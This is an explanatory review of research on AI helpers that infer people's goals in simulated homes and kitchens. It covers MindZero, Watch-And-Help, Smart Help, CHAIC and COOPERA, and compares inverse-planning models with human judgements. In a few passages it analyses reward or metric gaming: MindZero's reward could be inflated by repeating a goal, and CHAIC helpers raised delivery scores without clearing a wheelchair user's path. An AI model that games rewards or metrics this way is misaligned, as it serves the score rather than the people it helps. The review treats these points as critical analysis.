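In Ma and colleagues' tests of GOOD, language models also play the users, each with a written profile, in grocery shopping, coding and a household robot task. As in ADAPT, the simulated user talks but neither plans nor models the helper. Ma and colleagues report that in every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat helpers without a list of goals. This claim is fairly weak because they tried several versions and most of the scores came from language models acting as judges. In a small check on part of the household robot task, human raters' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.85.

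A separate test of the ranking step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the candidates, comparing them in pairs identified it every time, while simpler prompts identified it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, every method got only about a third of the questions right. NOPA has the same weakness when its network doesn't propose the right goal.

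## What helpers learn from simulated partners

NOPA's network learned which goals to propose from recordings of a simulated human working alone. Because a planner starts from a goal, each recording is already labelled with the correct one, and a network can learn from thousands of them to recognise what someone is doing. A simulated partner can also work beside the helper during reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn the most reward. Researchers can also use likelihoods from a planner to train a helper to guess goals well without giving it the correct ones.

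The original Watch-And-Help challenge relied on labelled demonstrations and live practice. Its 2020 scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons between its helpers are still useful because they separate what a helper learned from what it could already plan.

### Labelled demonstrations

Bob's goal network infers Alice's goal by processing a recording of her one step at a time and tracking the objects in view. *Watch-And-Help* scores the network's predictions by precision and recall.

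| Input to the network | Test goals | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | One activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Final state only | One activity | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | One activity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| None (chance level) | One activity | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Whole recording | Two activities mixed | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The final state is a poorer guide to Alice's goal than the whole recording, probably because a plate on the table at the end could have been there from the start. Her actions are the best guide. She only picks up objects that her goal requires, so a list of what she put where is nearly a list of her goal predicates. It would be harder to infer the goal of a person who moves a stack of plates to reach the glasses behind it.

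The scores fall sharply when a goal mixes two activities. Every training goal came from a single activity, so plates on the dinner table appeared together with forks and glasses, but never with apples in the fridge. *Watch-And-Help* attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the network relied too much on which predicates usually occur together. More recordings of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Alice's planner could easily have produced recordings of mixed activities, but the researchers kept these out of training to test how well the network handled new combinations. In a real home, people will combine chores in ways that nobody thought to include in the simulation.

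### Practice beside Alice

Even when Bob knows the goal, he must still decide what to do. All the helpers in this table work on two levels, as Alice does.

| Helper | Source of the goal | Chooses sub-goals with | Finds actions with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP (hierarchical planner) | Goal network | MCTS | Regression planner |
| Hybrid | Goal network | Learned policy | Regression planner |
| HRL (hierarchical reinforcement learning) | Goal network | Learned policy | Learned policy |
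| Random-goal helper | Random draw | MCTS | Regression planner |

HP is Alice's planner with a separate belief about where things are, so it needs no training. The Hybrid's high-level policy, which chooses the sub-goals, trained first on whole tasks alone and then beside Alice. During training, Bob received a reward of 2 whenever either of them satisfied a goal predicate, and lost 0.1 at every step.

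Suppose a goal has five predicates, and Alice would need 120 steps to complete it without useful help from Bob. Bob's total reward is then 10 − 12 = −2. If his help cuts the time to 80 steps, the total is 10 − 8 = 2. The predicates add 10 in both cases, whoever satisfies them, so Bob gets more reward when the goal is completed sooner and gains nothing from merely taking work away from Alice.

Practising beside Alice could therefore teach the Hybrid which sub-goals to leave to her. It is unclear how much the Hybrid learned this way, because *Watch-And-Help* reports no score for a Hybrid that had only practised alone. The policy was also trained only with Alice's true goal, never with a wrong guess, so it had no chance to learn that Alice may be undoing Bob's work because he has misunderstood her. In the tests, it received the goal network's guess and treated it as correct.

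HRL uses the same high-level policy as the Hybrid but did no better than a Bob who acts at random. Its low-level policy, which chooses the actions, had practised grabbing objects for 100,000 episodes and putting them somewhere for another 26,000. In most of its failures, HRL picked up the right object but didn't put it in the right place. Alice didn't cause this weakness, because the low-level policy practised without her. At the time, a planner was much better at moving objects and needed no training.

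HP and the Hybrid both helped effectively using the goals that the network inferred. The random-goal helper was as capable as HP but made things worse, because it often undid Alice's work. Its goals conflicted with Alice's in 40 per cent of its episodes, and in 65 per cent of those that involved putting groceries away or preparing a meal. These two activities share seven kinds of food, which go in the fridge in the first and on the dinner table in the second, so after a wrong guess the two agents often try to move the same item, such as a cupcake, to different places.

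The 40 per cent figure comes from tests with one activity at a time. When the goals mixed two activities, Alice succeeded in 95.4 per cent of episodes alone but only 88.6 per cent with HP's help. HP still achieved an average speedup of 0.21, so it seems to have saved time in many episodes but caused failures in a few that Alice would have finished without it.

The goal network's errors can explain both effects. If it misses a plate that Alice wants on the table, she has to fetch the plate herself, which takes no longer than it would have without Bob. If it wrongly predicts that the plate belongs in the dishwasher, Alice and Bob can keep undoing each other's work, as with the wine glass. The network's precision on mixed activities was 0.68, so about a third of the conditions it predicted were wrong. Bob also couldn't revise his guess once he had started helping. *Watch-And-Help* concludes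 that a helper should keep adjusting its inference while it works, as NOPA later did.

### Scoring guesses without the answers

A recording from a real home wouldn't come with a label saying what the person wanted. MindZero, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is a way to train a helper without such labels. A language model sees what a person has done so far and lists several possible goals with a probability for each. Its reward depends on how well the list explains the person's actions:

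reward = Σ qᵢ × ln(P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The product inside the first logarithm is the joint probability of the actions and that goal, which is the likelihood of the actions under the goal times the goal's prior. The second half of the formula is the entropy of the model's probabilities.

In an example with invented numbers, someone has taken two forks out of a drawer. The joint probability of the goal and this action is 0.1 for setting the table and 0.025 for loading the dishwasher. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is 0.8 for the table and 0.2 for the dishwasher.

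| Probabilities from the model | First half | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, dishwasher 0 | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
| Table 0.5, dishwasher 0.5 | −3.00 | 0.69 | −2.30 |
| Table 0.8, dishwasher 0.2 | −2.58 | 0.50 | −2.08 |

The model earns the same reward for putting all its probability on the better goal as for splitting it evenly, and it earns more for the correct posterior than for either. Without the entropy term, certainty would earn the most, so the model would learn to put all its probability on one goal.

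The highest possible reward for a list of goals is the logarithm of the sum of their joint probabilities, here ln 0.125, or −2.08. If the model adds a third goal with a joint probability of 0.025, the maximum rises to ln 0.15, or −1.90, so proposing more goals that fit can also increase the reward. The formula as written can be exploited, because listing the table goal twice would raise the reward to −1.61. The household prompt tells the model to propose diverse goals, which may discourage this repetition.

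During training, the model produces 32 different answers for each situation and learns to favor those with above-average rewards. Once trained, it gives its probabilities directly.

### A planner as judge, then a language model

Zhang and colleagues used a planner to calculate the likelihoods in only one setting, a grid world where a simulated human has to bring two of eight coloured objects together. There are 28 possible pairs. At each step, the model outputs two candidate pairs, and the helper chooses its move by averaging over them. The prior was uniform, so the reward depended on the planner's likelihoods and the entropy.

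After training on 1,000 unlabelled episodes, two small models reached speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent, up from 1.4 and −0.1 per cent. The commercial models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash achieved no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept switching direction and never picked anything up.

The comparison somewhat favours MindZero. Its prompt included the hint that the human always collects the nearer object first, and required each guess to list the objects in that order. The prompts for the untrained models left this out, so some of MindZero's lead may come from the hint.

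In the household domain, MindZero is trained on the simulated human's behaviour but not on her planner's likelihoods. Instead, Qwen3-235B, a large language model, estimates the prior and the likelihood of her actions under each goal. The training set was 20 episodes, or 968 time steps.

In the 16 test episodes of Online Watch-And-Help, the helpers differed only in how they guessed the goal. The last column shows how much computation the guessing took, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

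| Source of the guesses | Speedup | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 213 |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 19.1% | 201 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% | 656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with MindZero | 17.4% | 608 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 1,102 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | Not public |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | Not public |

After training, the small Qwen3-4B model helped better than Qwen3-235B, the model that had judged its guesses, and used less than a fifth of the computation. This may be because judging whether a goal explains someone's actions is easier than coming up with the goal. The small model had also been trained on 20 episodes of this simulated human's behaviour, while the large one had not been trained on her behaviour at all. The table's computation figures exclude training, which took eight high-end graphics processors, half of them to run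 the judge.

Zhang and colleagues' plots show MindZero's guesses becoming steadily more accurate over an episode, staying well ahead of those of the untrained small models and roughly level with those of much larger ones. Their listed accuracy figures come from a separate test with multiple-choice questions about a person searching for an object. On that test, MindZero raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.8 to 72.7 per cent. AutoToM, which runs inverse planning for each question, reached 54.7 per cent with the same model and needed about 14 times as much computation as MindZero. With Gemini 3 Flash, however, AutoToM reached 80.2 per cent, more than any version of MindZero.

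The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the entropy, the speedup on Online Watch-And-Help fell from 19.1 to 5.2 per cent, because the model converged on one goal too early. Allowing only one guess at a time cut the speedup to 10.3 per cent. Removing the prior reduced it only to 17.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be noise with 16 episodes. The prior keeps the model from guessing a goal that includes every object in the apartment, which would make anything the person picks up look sensible.

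### MindZero with real people

MindZero's household training used no data from real people. To test whether MindZero would work with them, Zhang and colleagues recruited 12 Johns Hopkins University students to take the simulated human's place in four of the test tasks. The students controlled their character through a computer interface, alone or with one of three helpers. The table gives the average number of steps.

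| Task | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| B | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| C | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| D | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

MindZero saved steps and beat the untrained model in all four tasks, while the untrained model slowed people down in two. MindZero's average speedup with people is close to the 19.1 per cent it achieved with the simulated human. This is good evidence that a helper can learn something useful to people from a simulated partner.

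The size of the benefit is much less certain, because it ranged from 8 per cent in one task to 38 per cent in another. The standard error for MindZero is 6.3 percentage points, which matches the spread across the four tasks, so the average is less precise than the 12 participants might suggest. The difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant, but a comparison over four tasks could easily miss a real difference.

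### Partners with physical limits

Alice can reach every shelf and lift every object in her goal, and she never minds when Bob does her work for her. But someone who can't open the microwave may want help with only that and prefer to do the rest of the cooking. *Smart Help* simulates people like this making breakfast, putting food away or making coffee in AI2-THOR, a 3D home simulator.

The simulated human knows her task and follows an expert plan that divides it into goals, such as getting a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Six numbers describe how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open things, close them, turn them on and turn them off. An action that exceeds her abilities fails. The helper has to infer her goals and abilities from what it sees her do.

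A network first learns to infer the simulated human's goals and abilities from about 60,000 short, labelled recordings of it, made while the helper moved at random. The researchers then freeze this network, and the helper practises with the simulated human. The helper receives a reward of 20 for completing one of the human's goals, but loses 30 if the human could have completed it alone.

Suppose the partner is making coffee and can do everything except turn the machine on. The task has four goals: get the mug, put it in the machine, turn the machine on and turn it off. Before the small penalty for each step, a helper that does all four earns 4 × 20 − 3 × 30, or −10, while one that only turns the machine on earns 20.

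The timing of this penalty mattered a great deal. In the next table, the helping rate is how often the helper helped when she needed it, and the necessity score is how much of its help was necessary.

| Training | Tasks completed | Helping rate | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without the penalty | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.408 |
| Short, with the penalty from the start | 0.181 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
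| Long, without the penalty | 0.488 | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| Long, with the penalty added later | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.498 |
| Planner that knows the true goal | 0.593 | 0.678 | 0.610 |

When the penalty applied from the start, the helper seems to have learned to hold back before it learned to help. Adding the penalty later left the completion rate almost unchanged and raised the necessity score by about four points, a modest gain. The published necessity scores don't quite fit their definition, though. The formula counts a failed task as zero, so the score should never exceed the share of tasks completed, but it does in three of the five rows, counting the planner's.

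The helper also completed more tasks when it learned about its partner's abilities. The version with short training and no penalty completed 41.9 per cent of tasks with that information and 37.4 per cent without it.

*Smart Help* presents the penalty as a way to protect people's self-esteem, but the simulated human has no feelings about being helped. The helper learned to avoid a penalty that the researchers set, and the paper reports no trials with people to check whether they find its restraint considerate. The tests also left out every case in which the simulated human could have finished the task alone, so they don't show whether the helper can hold back when someone needs no help.

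*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents CHAIC, a challenge that simulates four people with physical limits: a child who can reach no higher than 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user who can be blocked by furniture, a frail person with a sixth of normal strength, and someone pushing a bicycle while looking after a child who may run away. The simulated people collect objects and carry them to a goal location, following handwritten rules. For example, they pick up a container early if they can, and deliver what they are carrying when time is running out.

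When one of them tries something beyond their limit, it sometimes works anyway:

probability of success = exp(−excess / a) / b

The excess is how far the action goes beyond the limit, and a and b are constants. If a is 0.3 metres and b is 2 (invented figures), a child reaching for something 30 centimetres too high succeeds 18 per cent of the time. A helper therefore can't be sure from one failure that the object is out of reach, or from one success that the next attempt will work.

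The helper has to recognise these attempts through its own camera. Du and colleagues trained an action recogniser on 3,000 video clips of the simulated people, labelled with actions such as a successful or failed attempt to pick something up. It labelled about 86 per cent of the validation clips correctly. GPT-4 then used the recognised actions to decide how to help.

With this helper, the pair delivered more objects in all eight tasks than the simulated person did alone. The share of objects delivered rose from 30 to 38 per cent when a child needed objects from high places, and from 7 to 42 per cent when furniture blocked a wheelchair. In the furniture-moving task, it rose from 17 to 69 per cent, but a helper that chose its plans at random reached 48 per cent. The helper is six times as strong as the frail person, so almost anything it does in this task is useful.

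These gains are weak evidence of how well the helper understood its partner. In the seven tasks where this was measured, the partner wanted only 25 to 74 per cent of the objects the helper delivered. Where furniture blocked the wheelchair, the language-model helpers often carried objects themselves instead of clearing the way. This still raises the score, because the score counts deliveries and does not measure whether the wheelchair user can move around again.

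Du and colleagues also retrained the *Smart Help* method on their own tasks. Its network predicted the simulated person's goal correctly 93 per cent of the time, using the true record of her actions instead of camera images, but the pair still delivered fewer objects than the person working alone in five of the eight tasks. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from images and to their slow simulator, which took a full day to run 10,000 training steps. HRL's low-level policy in Watch-And-Help was trained for 126,000 episodes. A network can learn a good deal about goals from recordings, but the helper also needs enough training to use that information when it acts.

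### Partners with habits and changing needs

Each of these simulated people has one task per episode, and the helper never meets them again. A helper in a real home would see the same people every day and could learn that one reads in the morning while another cleans. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates people over several days. Its team, which includes Xavier Puig of Watch-And-Help, is separate from the Ma and colleagues who developed GOOD.

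A language model simulates each person from a profile of their job, preferences, habits and personality. Every hour between 9 am and 9 pm, it chooses an intention, such as cleaning the living room, and breaks it down into tasks that suit the home and the time of day. It also takes into account a record of what the person has already done that day, which is cleared each morning, so the days vary around a routine. The simulated person acts on these intentions without inferring what the robot is trying to do.

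The robot watches a video of the person's first task, such as putting a plate on the table, infers their intention, and works out how to help with the rest. The person gives feedback on its help at the end of the day. The robot uses this to update its profile of them and to retrain two classifiers, one for whether an intention suits this person at this hour and one for whether a task does.

The next table gives the robot's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the last day in four situations.

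| Robot | One person, one home | One person, new home daily | Three people, one home | Three people, three homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
| Without personal traits | 0.481 | 0.443 | 0.239 | 0.206 |
| Without earlier activities | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.299 |

Knowing a person's traits hardly helps the robot when it always assists the same person, since it can learn their routine directly from the feedback. When it rotates between three people, it needs the traits to tell their routines apart, and its score falls by almost half without them. Knowing what the person did earlier in the day gives a smaller benefit, but it does so in all four situations.

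Ma and colleagues then measured how much of this learning carried over to new homes and new people. After helping someone in four homes, the robot scored 0.465 with the same person in a fifth, compared with 0.269 for a robot that hadn't worked with them before. After helping three people, it scored 0.343 with a fourth, compared with 0.258 without that experience. Most of what it learns therefore seems to be about particular people, although some of it helps with strangers.

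Six real people also took part. In one test, they recorded what they intended to do over five days, and in another they made the simulated person's decisions live. The robot's scores were close to those with simulated people, such as 0.498 and 0.488 with one person in one home, compared with 0.505. But a language model turned the recorded intentions into tasks, and the live participants chose from lists of objects and movements the program had picked out. Both procedures make people behave more like the simulation than they would at home.

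### Habits a helper might inherit

A helper that learns from a simulated partner may come to depend on that partner's habits. Alice, for example, closes a cupboard when she has finished with it. A helper trained with her could learn that an open cupboard means she still needs something from it, and would then misread anyone who leaves cupboards open. This is conjecture, since none of these papers tests it. To test it properly, researchers could train two copies of a helper with partners who differ in one habit, then try each copy with both partners.

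Some helpers do have an assumption about their partner's habits built in. In MindZero's grid world, the model's instructions describe a human who collects the nearer object first, and the helper goes for the other one. Someone who preferred to start with the farther object would keep heading for the same object as the helper. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them down.

The smallest model trained with MindZero, Llama-3.2-3B, couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on guesses from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. After the full training, its speedup was only 4.3 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the larger model. The researchers think it had memorised the poor quality of those guesses along with the format. They didn't test this explanation, and a smaller model might have learned less anyway.

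In COOPERA, the robot and the simulated person both normally use language models from the Llama family, which may make it easier for the robot to guess what the person will do. When Ma and colleagues gave the robot a model from another family, its score fell in all four situations, from 0.439 to 0.362 in the worst case. The replacement was also smaller, so either difference could have caused the drop.

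The trial of MindZero with students is some evidence that its guesses in the household tasks did not depend heavily on the simulated human's habits. If they had, MindZero should have helped the students much less than it helped the simulated human, and it didn't. But with four tasks and such varied results, a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed.

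## Whether the models' inferences match human judgements

The trial with students tested whether MindZero's guesses were useful to people, but not whether people watching the same actions would have made the same guesses. A helper can be useful without reasoning as a person does. But a program that replaces a person in a task where each partner has to infer what the other is thinking should probably draw conclusions similar to a person's from the same actions.

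The question applies to the helper in Watch-And-Help, but not to Alice, and to every agent in the cooking games.

### Watching two cooks

Wang and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each received $0.80 for 10 to 15 minutes' work. The researchers used two practice questions to check that people understood the instructions, and kept the data from 45 participants.

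Participants watched six scenes of two cooks, split into stages across 15 questions. Each question showed the recipe, the paths the cooks had taken so far and the sub-tasks that were ready to start. Participants rated each possible allocation on a slider from "not likely at all" to "certainly". In one practice question, they rated how likely it was that the blue chef was plating a tomato alone, that the red chef was plating it alone, and that the two were plating it together. Each participant set 51 sliders in the experiment.

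The sliders for a question did not have to add up to one, so the researchers rescaled each participant's answers into probabilities. For example, settings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They averaged these probabilities across participants and correlated the averages with the posterior that Bayesian Delegation computes from the same moves. They did the same for the four simpler agents.

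| Model | Correlation with the average participant |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 0.78 |
| Uniform priors | 0.69 |
| Fixed beliefs | 0.69 |
| Divide and conquer | 0.56 |
| Greedy | 0.17 |

Bayesian Delegation accounts for about 61 per cent of the variation in participants' average judgements, based on the squared correlation, compared with about 47 per cent for both uniform priors and fixed beliefs. An average over 45 people usually contains little noise, so the remaining 39 per cent probably includes some real differences between the model and the participants. Wang and colleagues don't report how well one half of the participants' judgements predict the other half's, which would show how high a correlation is possible.

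Removing either the prior or the updating lowers the correlation by about 0.09, so the two seem equally important here. In the cooking results, however, the prior mattered far more than updating for two cooks. Updating may therefore be a large part of how people understand what a team is doing, even where it adds little to the team's speed.

The Divide and Conquer model assigns zero probability to the cooks sharing a sub-task, although participants rated that possibility too. The Greedy model does worst, and it is the only one of the five that ignores the other cook completely.

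Bayesian Delegation's lead over the two middle models is less certain than it looks in the table. If the 51 averages were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its score would run from about 0.64 to 0.87, which includes both of the other models' scores. The averages are not independent, because the answers to a question add up to one and each scene continues from one question to the next. Wang and colleagues don't report a paired test, which could still show a reliable difference because all the models were tested on the same scenes.

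The preprint describes the model as never trained on human data, while the journal version states that Wang and colleagues chose β to maximise the correlation with these judgements. Tuning one parameter can't do much to fit 51 numbers, so this only slightly qualifies the preprint's description. But the fixed-beliefs model doesn't use β, so it couldn't have benefited from the tuning.

### A tomato on the counter

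In one scene, the cook on the left puts a chopped tomato on the counter. It could be passing the tomato along for plating. But a cook can hold only one object, so it could also be freeing its hands to chop the lettuce.

In an example with invented numbers, the model starts with a probability of 0.3 for plating the tomato and 0.7 for chopping the lettuce. Putting the tomato down is equally likely under both, so the probabilities don't change. If each of the next two moves has a likelihood of 0.8 under plating and 0.2 under chopping, the probability of plating rises to 0.63 and then to 0.87. A model with fixed beliefs would leave it at 0.3.

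In the actual scene, plating also became the more probable explanation after a few more steps. Bayesian Delegation's prior didn't match what participants believed, but its updates had corrected this by the end. The scene is a good test of inverse planning because one action carries little information, so the model's estimate should change little until there is better evidence.

In other scenes, the same allocation was most probable for both the model and the participants, but the model gave it a much higher probability. The slider method may explain part of this gap. Someone who is almost certain may still leave the other sliders a little above zero, and rescaling turns those small amounts into noticeable probability. Averaging across participants also lowers the probability of the top allocation when a few people choose a different one, even if everyone is confident.

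### Judging whether someone is helping

Bayesian Delegation assumes that the cooks are on the same side. Outside such games, an observer may first have to work out whether one person is trying to help another at all. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extended inverse planning to this question by giving one agent a stake in another's success:

helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − (cost of the helper's action)

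The number ρ measures how much the helper cares about the other agent. It is positive for someone who wants to help and negative for someone who wants to hinder. NOPA's value formula also weighs a benefit to someone else against the helper's own effort, but has no setting for hindering.

The study's mazes each contain a large agent, a small agent, a flower and a tree, and half also contain a boulder. The small agent wants to reach either the flower or the tree. The large agent may also want to reach one of them, or it may want to help or hinder the small agent. Only the large agent can push things, including the small agent.

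Moving reduces the large agent's reward by 1, and staying still reduces it by 0.1. Suppose that pushing the boulder aside would raise the small agent's expected reward by 0.5 (an invented figure). If ρ is 1, the large agent gains 0.5 from the push, which is less than the extra 0.9 it loses by moving, so the push isn't worthwhile. If ρ is 3, it gains 1.5 and the push is worthwhile. A hinderer with a ρ of −3 would also gain 1.5 by putting the boulder in the way, if this lowered the small agent's expected reward by 0.5.

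The large agent in the model plans with the small agent's goal in mind. The observer knows neither agent's goal and has to infer both from how they move.

Ullman and colleagues showed twenty adults 96 clips, made by stopping each of 24 videos at four points. After each clip, the adults chose one of four goals for the large agent and rated their confidence. The researchers averaged the choices, giving more weight to confident ones, and compared them with an inverse-planning model and a model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether it was shrinking. They fitted the weights of the cues to the participants' average answers.

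| Large agent's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Inverse planning and the cues have similar overall correlations with human judgements, but they are good at different things. Cues work well for an agent that is heading for a tree, because the distance to the tree keeps falling. They are much less useful for telling help from hindrance, since an agent has to get close to someone to do either. On that task, inverse planning reached a correlation of 0.73 and the cues 0.44.

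In one video, the large agent wandered over both the flower and the tree, so it might have wanted either. Then it stepped into the small agent's path. Participants and the inverse-planning model treated this single step as strong evidence of hindering. Eight frames later, the cue model still did not distinguish helping from hindering.

The cue model also transferred poorly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the videos without a moving boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it was 0.36. Bob's goal network in Watch-And-Help was similarly less accurate when familiar chores appeared in new combinations. By contrast, a planner can compute which actions would help in a new layout, such as pushing, clearing the path or moving aside.

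By the end of the videos, the inverse-planning model's most probable goal matched the one participants favoured in 23 of the 24 cases, but the two sometimes differed earlier. In one scene, the small agent was already close to the flower when the large agent came up behind it, pushed it one step closer and went off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because the small agent hardly needed the push and a helper could have saved itself the effort.

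This disagreement seems relevant to household helpers. A robot that passes someone a fork they are already reaching for saves them almost nothing, so under NOPA's formula it normally wouldn't do so. People may still see this as helpful. Ullman and colleagues note a related limitation of their model. It helps only if there is some chance of success, but people often help others towards goals they are unlikely to reach.

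### Meaning to help and making a difference

In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg distinguish the intention to help from its effect, using the example of a child who wants to help on a shopping trip but slows a parent down. Sarah Wu was also a lead author of the Bayesian Delegation work.

In the researchers' first experiment, a red agent tries to reach a star in limited time while a blue agent, which can move boxes, tries to help or hinder it. Different groups of participants judged what the blue agent intended, whether the red agent would have succeeded without it, how much effort the blue agent made and how responsible it was for the outcome. An inverse-planning model predicted the average judgements of intention with a correlation of 0.93. To predict judgements of whether the red agent would have succeeded alone, the researchers removed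 the blue agent from the model and simulated the red agent's attempt many times. These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' judgements.

Participants used both kinds of judgement when they assigned responsibility. They thought the blue agent was about equally likely to be helping, and had made about the same effort, in two of the scenes, but they held it more responsible for the success in the scene where the red agent couldn't have managed alone.

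Speedup, the main score in the household tests, measures only the effect of a robot's actions, not its intentions. A robot could therefore look helpful to observers and still have a speedup of zero.

### Judging plans for moving blocks

The agents in these experiments are simple figures on a grid. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar approach works when the agent has arms and the objects have weight. They studied a person working alone to arrange blocks on a table, not in a kitchen.

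In the first experiment, participants looked at pictures of five coloured blocks. In some trials, a hand was touching one block, and participants judged which of two finished arrangements the person was aiming for. In others, they saw the starting and finished arrangements and judged which of two first moves the person had made. They answered with a slider between the two options.

The model, GenEA, plans at three levels. It chooses which block to pick up or put down, calculates the arm movements and then simulates how gravity affects the blocks. It assigns higher probability to plans that take less energy. The simulation matters because gravity can move some blocks into place. In one problem, pulling out the red block lets the blocks resting on it drop into their final places, so the person doesn't have to move them one by one.

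GenEA's preferences correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 60 participants. Shah and colleagues found a significantly weaker match for a version without the physics and for a rule of thumb based on how many blocks were left to move or how far they had to go. In a second experiment, on whether the person had used one hand or two, the correlation was 0.93.

This is good evidence that people read goals from efficient plans even when the plans involve bodies and falling objects. It has little direct bearing on Bayesian Delegation, because the cooks there pick up a tomato by walking into it. The evidence also doesn't involve a partner, so it can't show how people infer who is doing which part of a shared job.

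### What a high correlation leaves open

All these correlations use judgements averaged across observers, and the average may not match any one observer's judgement. Suppose 27 of 45 observers are 90 per cent sure a cook is going for the tomato, and the other 18 are 90 per cent sure it is going for the lettuce. The average probability for the tomato is 0.58. A model that gives 0.58 matches the average exactly, but its output implies that the scene is ambiguous when every observer found it clear.

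A helper usually deals with one person, so differences between people's judgements matter. In the comparison with human raters, CLIPS agreed with the average judgement better than the typical participant did. Wang and colleagues plot the standard error of each average, which indicates how precisely they measured the average, not how much people differed. With 45 participants, a standard error of 0.05 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.34, which is a wide spread on a scale from zero to one. Wu and colleagues plot individual judgements beside the averages for some scenes, which shows the spread directly.

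The samples also leave out people who found the task confusing or answered carelessly. Wang and colleagues dropped a quarter of their participants. Shah and colleagues dropped 23 of 83 because their answers reversed when the same problem reappeared in different colours. These checks are sensible, but they make the remaining participants more consistent than the general public.

A correlation also ignores the scale of the answers. If observers give three possibilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is almost perfect, even though the model assigns considerably more probability to the first. Wu and colleagues report that their model's predictions of intention, which had a correlation of 0.93, were typically off by about 17 points on a 100-point slider.

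Errors of that size can change what a helper does. In the earlier example of fetching a plate, helping became worthwhile at a probability of about 0.31. A helper would therefore fetch the plate if its model put the probability at 0.4 but not at 0.25, even though either model's estimates might correlate well with human observers' judgements over a whole set of scenes.

### From observer to partner

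The sliders record what people think when they are given a list of possibilities and time to consider each one. A cook in a busy kitchen has no such list, and their partner would move on to another task while they were deciding. Shah and colleagues also recorded response times. In the first experiment, the correlation between response time and the gap between the two options in GenEA's calculations was −0.54, so people tended to be slower when the options were closer.

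A partner also knows her own intentions, which an observer has to infer. If she is walking towards the tomato, she knows whether she means to chop it. Bayesian Delegation leaves this knowledge out by design, so outsiders' judgements are a natural test of its inference. But they can't show whether people who are cooking also set aside their own intentions. I suspect that many don't, and that they expect a partner to notice what they had in mind.

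People who make the same inference may still act differently. Suppose three people all believe that their partner is probably chopping the lettuce, and would therefore set the sliders to the same positions. One might start on the tomato, as Bayesian Delegation would. Another might wait a moment to be sure, or fetch a plate that the team will need later. The third might go for the lettuce anyway because it is closer.

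The value of β has the same limitation. It was fitted to observers' beliefs, so it doesn't measure how often people make poor moves when they cook.

The 45 participants watched and did not cook, so the experiment doesn't test how people divide work. Neither version of the Bayesian Delegation paper reports how people divide the work in these kitchens, or compares the algorithm's allocations with those of human teams. The studies of mazes and blocks also report only people's judgements.

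Researchers could compare the model with people directly, even if the algorithm is too slow to play with them. They could record pairs of people making a salad in the same kitchens without speaking, then run Bayesian Delegation on the recordings. At each point, they would check how much probability the model had given to the sub-task each person did next. Running the fixed-beliefs model on the same recordings would show whether people respond to what their partner is doing, or mostly start on the nearest sensible job and keep out of the way.

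## Whether simulated partners behave like people

The observers in the cooking experiment never cooked, but researchers who study household chores have put people in the simulated human's place. *Watch-And-Help* compares people with its simulated human, Alice, in three ways. Alice plans towards a goal it already knows and doesn't infer its helper's goal. In the first comparison, people did the chores alone. In the second, observers rated how human the results looked, and in the third, people worked with a helper.

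### The same chores with a person in control

The researchers picked 30 test tasks, six from each activity. Six people controlled Alice's body, and two of them did each task. On average, people needed slightly fewer steps than Alice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). If people and Alice really performed alike, a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time, and researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%.

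Another eight people watched replays of these tasks. Each task had one replay by a person and one by Alice. Every rater saw 15 replays, knew the goal, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the character behaved like a human with that goal. Alice's plans averaged 3.38 and people's averaged 3.72, again with no significant difference (p = .19).

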